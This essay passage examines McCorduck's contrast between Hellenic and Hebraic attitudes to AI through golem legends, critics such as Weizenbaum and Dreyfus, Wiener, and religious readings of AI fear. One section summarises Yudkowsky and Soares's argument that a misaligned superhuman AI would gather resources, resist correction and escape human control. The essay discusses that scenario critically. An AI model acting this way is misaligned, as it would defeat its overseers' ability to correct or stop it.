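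Idel's best evidence is how other mystics treated the same tale. Isaac of Acre, writing around 1300, left out the warning and presented the speaking man as a triumph. In his account, Rava could give his creature only an animal soul, but Jeremiah and Ben Sira were so nearly perfect that they could give theirs reason and speech. Isaac therefore took a more capable golem as evidence of its maker's greater perfection. This is the opposite of the Hebraic attitude, though Isaac was a devout Jew writing about the story that best supports that attitude.

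### A body without a soul

Later rabbis asked where a golem stood in Jewish law. Around 1700 Tzvi Ashkenazi, whose grandfather Elijah of Chełm had supposedly made one, considered whether a golem could be one of the ten men needed for public prayer (cited in Biberfeld, 2020, *A Made Man*). He concluded that it could not, arguing from the Talmud that Zeira would not have destroyed Rava's man if he could have counted as a tenth. Jewish Journal's *The Real Danger of AI* gives the reason that a golem is a body without a soul. The Forward's *Letting Loose the Golem on Society's Dilemmas* mentions another question, whether killing a golem is murder.

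These questions concern what a golem is owed and what it can do for others. Ashkenazi denied the golem full human standing, but that did not condemn the person who made it. He is unlikely to have meant to disgrace his grandfather, who was said to have made one.

### Rabbi Loew's servant

The best-known golem is a much later figure. The Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* retells a version in which Rabbi Loew of Prague makes a man of clay and brings him to life by putting a holy word in his mouth. The golem does chores and protects the Jewish quarter until he flies into a rage, smashing buildings and uprooting trees. Loew pulls out the word, the golem falls to dust, and the rabbi resolves never to make another. In some tellings, the trouble starts because Loew forgot to deactivate him for the Sabbath.

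Judah Loew was a real rabbi who died in 1609, but Idel found no historical reason to credit him with a golem. In the nineteenth century the story of Elijah of Chełm was just as popular, and the Prague story about Loew displaced it only around 1900. The most influential version of the Prague story is a 1909 book by Yudl Rosenberg, who falsely claimed to have used a 300-year-old manuscript. According to Rubin, even Rosenberg only hinted at a rampage, which comes more from other versions, including Paul Wegener's 1920 film and a tale by one of the Grimm brothers.

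Loew commented on Rava's man without any sign of alarm. He wrote that Rava purified himself, studied the divine names and drew close to God before creating the man. According to Loew, the man could not speak because no maker can produce his own equal, just as God cannot create a second God. So Loew thought an artificial man would always fall short of a human being, but he did not say making one was wrong.

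Idel finds golems that physically endanger their makers only from the late sixteenth century onward. The danger in these stories is that the golem grows or runs wild, not that anyone will worship its maker. In the Loew legend, the rabbi is careless with a powerful servant and has to turn it off. The legend is therefore a poor example of the Second Commandment, though it works well as a story about AI risk.

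### What the golem permits

Byron Sherwin, an American rabbi, drew almost the opposite lesson from the golem in *Golems Among Us* (2004). As Rubin summarizes it, Sherwin argued that God left the world unfinished so that humans could carry on the work. He cited a parable in which a king leaves his servants flour, flax and grapes, then rewards the one who turned them into something useful and punishes the one who merely guarded them. On this view, humans are meant to imitate God, so long as they do not imagine that they can create from nothing or that they no longer need God. Sherwin approved of genetic engineering and stem cell research under suitable conditions. But he thought that merging humans with machines would violate human nature, and he wanted the law to stop treating corporations, which he also called golems, as persons.

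Rubin accepts that respected rabbis have held similar views of human creativity, but he doubts that the golem supports them as well as Sherwin thought. In the Talmud, the person who becomes God's partner in creation is a judge who reaches a true verdict, not an inventor. Rubin's larger objection is that Sherwin reads the older texts with the twentieth-century golem as his model. In some 1,500 years of discussion, golems were rarely useful or dangerous. They showed their makers' piety and learning, and usually their limitations as well.

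This weakens the golem as a guide to biotechnology, but it does not make creating a golem a sin. The same objection applies to people who cite the golem's rampage as an ancient Jewish warning against AI, since they rely on the same late version of the story.

When the Weizmann Institute in Israel built a new computer, Scholem drew on the Prague legend and jokingly suggested the name Golem Aleph, roughly "Golem Number One." The institute agreed on condition that he come and explain the name. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, he told the audience on 17 June 1965 that the old golem ran on twenty-two letters and the new one on two symbols, zero and one. "This is progress," he said. He doubted that Loew's golem could correct its mistakes, whereas the computer seemed able to learn, and he congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on doing better than the old ones.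 He ended by telling the machine and its builder, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world." Scholem saw golem-making as competition with God, but he was evidently at ease with a computer, though he still thought the danger worth mentioning.

McCorduck treated the golem lightly too. In 1977 she called Loew's story too familiar to repeat and left out the golem's rampage. She found the story more charming because AI scientists claimed descent from Loew. They would be unlikely to boast of that descent if they thought making a golem was blasphemous.

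### Lull, Albertus and Simon the magician

McCorduck's Christian examples also do not fit her labels neatly. Ramon Lull's *Ars Magna* used rotating discs marked with letters that stood for attributes of God, such as goodness and greatness. Turning the discs produced combinations that were supposed to lead a reasoner to the truth. McCorduck joked that it would spare him "the trouble of thinking." The device did not think, but Lull took a Hellenic attitude toward mechanical reasoning, which he saw as a help to his faith and meant to use for missionary work.

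The legend of Albertus Magnus's talking head contains both attitudes. Albertus, a bishop and later a saint, makes the head and consults it, which is Hellenic. Aquinas destroys it, which looks Hebraic, though the reported motives make that less clear. The only reason given in McCorduck's source is that the head offended him, and she wondered what it had said. In another common version, the head keeps talking while he is trying to study.

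A much better example of blasphemy comes from an early Christian book, the *Recognitions of Clement*, which Idel quotes. Its villain, Simon Magus, boasts that he made a boy by turning air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh. He calls this "a much nobler work than God the Creator" achieved, because God had used only earth. Idel considers it one of the most conspicuous cases of hubris. Simon claims the same rivalry with God that the opponents of AI in McCorduck's account feared, but the writer who condemns him for it is a Christian.

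### A general fear under a Jewish name

McCorduck was right that the Bible contains a deep suspicion of made things that people might worship, and the story of Jeremiah's golem extends that suspicion to artificial men. "Hebraic" is a fair name for this suspicion but not for the belief that making such beings is wrong in itself, since only a few Jewish texts express that belief and many others omit or contradict it.

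"Hebraic" is an even worse name for the fear that a machine will escape control, because almost everyone has imagined that happening. The fear appears in the Prague legend, but also in *Frankenstein* and many other places. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, barely mentioned the golem in his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* beyond the title. He illustrated the dangers of machines with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," the *Arabian Nights* and "The Monkey's Paw," a horror story about wishes that come true in the wrong way.

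The Second Commandment has led people to this kind of mistake before. Ehrlich describes a long-standing cliché that Judaism has always rejected images, which is contradicted by the seals, ivories and figurines that archaeologists have dug up in Israel. Many people concluded from the cliché that Jews had no talent for art, and even the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber called the ancient Jews "ear people" rather than "eye people." A reader who takes McCorduck's label literally could easily make a similar mistake about Jews and thinking machines.

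## Does the contrast explain optimism and fear about AI?

McCorduck called the early AI researchers Hellenic but was vaguer about their critics. In her 1977 talk, she said that the field's opponents represented "a tradition as ancient as the urge to create artificial intelligences," and immediately turned to Moses. This comes close to calling them all Hebraic, though she did not apply the word to any living critic. In "Dissenters," the chapter of her memoir about people who opposed AI, she did not use the word. She instead described the attacks as "AI's Dionysian side," after the Greek god of wine and frenzy.

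McCorduck's 1979 book contains a more useful division, between whether anyone can create artificial intelligence and whether anyone should if it is possible. She discussed Mortimer Taube and Hubert Dreyfus, who mostly answered the first question, in a part titled "Resistance." She left Joseph Weizenbaum, who mostly answered the second, for a later chapter about both questions.

### Charlatans and archfiends

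Taube, an information scientist, compared AI to astrology in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961) and accused its founders of selling nonsense to a gullible public, though he allowed that they seemed to believe it. Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, compared AI to alchemy. Both were making the charge of fraud, or at least error, which is one of the three accusations in McCorduck's definition of the Hebraic attitude, and evidence can answer it. In 2004 Dreyfus phoned a radio programme during an appearance by McCorduck to point out that the best car in a US military race for driverless vehicles had covered only 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. Several cars finished the following year's race, a result that bears on his objection but would not bear on a charge that driverless cars were blasphemous.

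John Searle, another Berkeley philosopher, made the charge in a form that is harder to test. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but produces answers that look fluent by following rules for matching Chinese symbols. He argued that a computer could likewise give perfect answers without understanding them. McCorduck thought translation software had "all but closed down" this argument. But Searle had already assumed that the answers were good, so better translation does not refute him.

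Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, believed that AI was possible and feared what people would do with it. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his view that, because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, people "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." The word "now" makes his objection depend on the state of the technology, as a religious ban would not. The magazine also calls him a "cranky prophet in the biblical mold," which describes his manner better than his argument.

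"Wicked" is the one of McCorduck's three words that best fits Weizenbaum's view of AI. McCorduck was especially offended by his suggestion that AI could bring about another Holocaust, and replied that the most repressive societies of the day, China and the Soviet Union, relied on ballpoint pens and guns. By 2019 she had conceded that he was right about companies and governments using AI to track people, but she blamed the people rather than the technology.

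In 1983 Weizenbaum wrote a hostile review of *The Fifth Generation*, a book by McCorduck and the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum. In the exchange of letters that followed in The New York Review of Books, Feigenbaum and McCorduck joked that for a decade they had been "either your favorite charlatans or your favorite archfiends." The joke shows they had noticed two separate complaints, one that they were frauds and the other that they were wicked. They also called Weizenbaum "the Torquemada of computing," after the Spanish inquisitor. He answered that his complaint was about their scholarship, including missing citations and the claim that computers produce information.

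### Where an opinion comes from

McCorduck often attributed her critics' views to their motives. When the physicist Arno Penzias lectured her by telephone for half an hour on why machines would never think, she wondered whether his beliefs as a deeply observant Conservative Jew were the reason. She suggested that Weizenbaum had taken up moralizing because he could no longer do science. She thought many critics could not bear for humans to come second in intelligence, which she called the Wicked Queen syndrome, after the queen in *Snow White* who asks her mirror who is the fairest of all.

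McCorduck may have been right about every one of these people, but it would not follow that their arguments were bad. Inferring that would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief false because of where it came from. Even if Penzias's faith made him doubt that machines could think, someone still had to examine his reasons. McCorduck did say she found them "pseudotechnical or not technical at all," which is a proper criticism and would apply equally to an atheist's reasons.

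The same goes for optimists. Even if some researchers wanted to build thinking machines because Homer had charmed them as children, their machines might still cure diseases. Mirowski's evidence that AI grew partly out of operations research does not make the optimists' hopes more reasonable.

The origin of an opinion matters if a person would have held it whatever the evidence, because others then have no reason to rely on that person's confidence. McCorduck cited Dreyfus as an example of "the committed mind that finds only what it expects to find," and added that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same. To show that an inherited attitude shapes opinions about AI, one would therefore have to find people whose opinions stay the same when the facts change.

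### Machines that do what they are told

Norbert Wiener's 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* looks like a promising place to find the Hebraic attitude. In its subtitle, Wiener promised to comment on points where cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, "impinges on religion." He had also noticed the hostility that McCorduck would describe thirteen years later. Urbanomic's *Cultivating Intelligence* quotes his remark that many people now felt toward cybernetics the disapproval once attached to "the sin of sorcery."

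Wiener took a practical lesson from stories about sorcery, in which magic is dangerous because it carries out commands literally. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," a young magician enchants a broom to do his chores and then cannot make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw," a couple wish for two hundred pounds on a magic paw and receive it as compensation when their son dies at work. A machine that was equally literal would be dangerous because it did exactly what it was told. Arbesman, a science writer, reads Wiener's use of "The Monkey's Paw" as an early discussion of what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

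Wiener did not want people to stop building machines. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he wrote that the future would demand much of human intelligence and would not be "a comfortable hammock" in which people are waited on by robot slaves. This is a criticism of the Hellenic attitude in its most comfortable form, since Hephaestus's attendants and Aristotle's self-weaving shuttles offer a similar life of ease. Wiener objected that such ease was an illusion, though he did not call it a sin.

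Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a much more alarming argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue, in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), that "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it." In outline, the reasoning goes like this:

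1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals line by line. They train it until it behaves well, and it may come out with goals that only happened to produce good behaviour during training.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after being switched off. A capable system with the wrong goal therefore has reason to gather resources and resist correction.
3. If the system is also far more capable than people are, they will not be able to stop it.

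Each step is open to dispute. Training might produce goals that are good enough, or systems might improve slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. But these disputes are about how machines and their makers will behave, and none of the steps mentions God. The conclusion is also conditional. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes the opening of the book's central claim, which concerns superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques." A sufficiently different technique might therefore be acceptable, whereas no technique would be if making a mind were blasphemous.

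The argument also conflicts with the charge of fraud. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, notes that AI companies want to build systems that can do anything a human can, and that recent progress seems to have brought this within reach. Taube would have thought that as gullible as anything the founders of AI said. McCorduck put "fraudulent" and "wicked" into one definition, but someone who fears a machine because it will outthink people cannot also hold that it does not think, at least in any sense that affects what it can do.

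Yudkowsky's history fits poorly with an explanation based on inherited attitudes. In 2000 he co-founded the institute that became MIRI in order to build superintelligence, and only later concluded that doing so would probably be fatal. His Orthodox Jewish upbringing came before both his enthusiasm and his alarm, so it cannot by itself explain why he went from one to the other.

Other people have also wanted to build the thing they fear. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they went on building AI. In 2004 McCorduck held a milder version of the same position, that the risks were real but worth taking. She doubted that people could refuse to build intelligent machines, because she saw such machines as part of the same long effort to collect knowledge that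 had produced libraries and encyclopedias. Neither label, Hellenic or Hebraic, accounts for both these people's fear of AI and their work on it.

### Is the fear religious all the same?

An argument with no religious premises can still appeal to people for religious reasons. In a 2025 Vox article about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Sigal Samuel argued that the claim that AI will kill everyone is more a worldview than an argument. This criticism is serious if it means that believers would read any evidence as confirmation, taking a chatbot's bad behavior as evidence that AI is dangerous and its good behavior as evidence that it is hiding something. But a view held in this way could still be true, so critics still need to address the steps of the argument.

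In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Thomas Moynihan finds religious patterns on both sides. Moynihan, a historian of ideas and a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, thinks the risks from AI are "very real." He asks why people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down both expect a moment when intelligence reaches perfection and ordinary humanity may end.

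Moynihan begins with the Greek word for perfect, *teleios*, which is related to *telos*, an end, and to a verb that means to finish or to die. Neoplatonist philosophers taught that a mind becomes perfect by losing everything that makes it separate, and Christian thinkers applied the idea to the whole of history. Some were wary, including Gregory of Nyssa, who warned in the fourth century against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection." Others wanted to reach perfection quickly, such as the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who tried to become divine by throwing off ordinary morality. Moynihan compares them to today's accelerationists, who want AI to advance without restraint. He also compares fears of a superintelligence that ignores human values to late medieval worries about what an all-powerful God could choose to do.

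If Moynihan is right, McCorduck was wrong to trace optimism about AI to the Greeks and fear of it to the Hebrews, because both attitudes descend from the same mixture of Greek philosophy and biblical religion. However, his evidence is mostly resemblance, and two ideas can resemble each other without one having come from the other. For example, a programmer who has never heard of William of Ockham can still worry about a system that nobody can switch off.

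Moynihan also explains what follows if the descent is real. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was Christian hope for the end of history in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that people had developed an idea of worldly progress because the promised end kept failing to arrive. Christianity had taught them to expect an answer about the purpose of history, and they asked too much of the new idea by looking to it for that answer. On Blumenberg's view, an idea can be sound even though people attach old hopes to it. Applying this to AI, Moynihan thinks that fear of extinction is legitimate, but that it is a mistake to expect a well-behaved superintelligence to settle every question for good.

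He also distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by giving the wicked what they deserve. After extinction, the universe continues with nobody left to deserve anything. The people McCorduck described in 2019, who fear "calling down divine wrath," fear an apocalypse in this sense, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe an extinction.

The religious pattern is at least as easy to find in McCorduck's own optimism as in the fear of AI. After recalling the "imaginary deities" who had failed to protect humanity, McCorduck wrote that people were at last ready to substitute the work of their own "enhanced, augmented minds." This is still a hope of salvation, but it relies on human minds instead of gods. It would be unfair to dismiss either the optimism or the fear because it follows a religious pattern.

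### Idolatry today

Some present-day critics appeal to the Second Commandment. The clearest case is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. They warn that putting a human artifact in God's place is idolatry, and cite Exodus 20:4. They also quote Psalm 115 on silent idols, and point out that AI can speak, or at least seems to, which could make it more seductive than the old idols. They add that people who worship AI would be worshipping humanity, which is much the same warning that Jeremiah's golem gave.

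Yet the Vatican does not object to building AI. The same note treats science and technology as part of human cooperation with God in perfecting creation, and accepts AI in medicine, education and other work so long as people remain responsible for it. It discusses separately from idolatry the danger that autonomous weapons might pose to human survival. It also insists that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it, which is closer to McCorduck's "fraudulent" than to her "blasphemous." So the Vatican uses the text on which she based the Hebraic attitude, but concludes that people may build AI as long as they do not worship it.

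Michael Rosen, who draws on Jewish tradition in *Like Silicon from Clay* (2025), offers a better way to sort opinions. He asks separately whether AI will become autonomous and whether the result will be good, which gives four positions. McCorduck expected autonomous machines and mostly welcomed them, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them and are terrified. The Vatican thinks AI will remain a tool, useful in responsible hands. Weizenbaum is harder to place, but much of his worry was about the power computers give to the people who run them, whether or not the machines are autonomous. McCorduck's two labels would group him with Yudkowsky and Soares, although their fears differ from his and would need different remedies.

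### Countries, robots and God

McCorduck's labels would be a poor guide to modern Greeks and Israelis, about whom she made no claim. In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34 percent were mainly concerned, 16 percent were mainly excited and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of adults were mainly concerned in Greece, the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil, the five most worried countries. Israelis were among the least worried.

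This is the opposite of what we would expect if the labels referred to nationalities, but it does not refute McCorduck. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and a person may worry about jobs or privacy without having any view on whether machines should have minds. Israel's large technology industry, rather than its religious tradition, could explain its result. Within many of the countries, younger and better-educated people were more excited than others, a difference with no obvious connection to the Hellenic or Hebraic traditions.

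A related theory about nations holds that the Japanese are friendlier to robots than Westerners because Shinto attributes spirits to objects as well as living things, while Christianity sets humans apart from everything else. McCorduck made a similar suggestion in her 1988 essay, and the technology writer Joi Ito argued for the theory in Wired in 2018. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had already tested the supposed difference in a study published in 2007. They gave a 14-question survey of negative attitudes toward robots to 467 people from seven countries, recruiting about half at universities and half from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

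Japanese participants were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative. Both countries are mostly Christian, so Christianity cannot explain the gap. The participants were students and robot-dog enthusiasts, who do not represent whole nations, so the study cannot establish which country likes robots best, but it makes the simple version of the theory hard to believe. In Pew's survey, the least worried country was South Korea, at 16 percent, which has many Christians and almost no Shinto followers.

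Experiments can test the effect of religion more directly. In *Thinking About God Increases Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making*, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023) reported a series of studies in which they prompted some participants to think about God, then offered recommendations from an AI system or a person. Those who had thought about God were more willing to accept the AI's advice. The researchers suggested that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which weakens their preference for human advisers. Studies that use brief reminders like this have often failed to replicate, and people can take a program's advice without approving of artificial minds. Still, if thinking about God generally turned people against thinking machines, these participants should have been less willing to accept the AI's advice.
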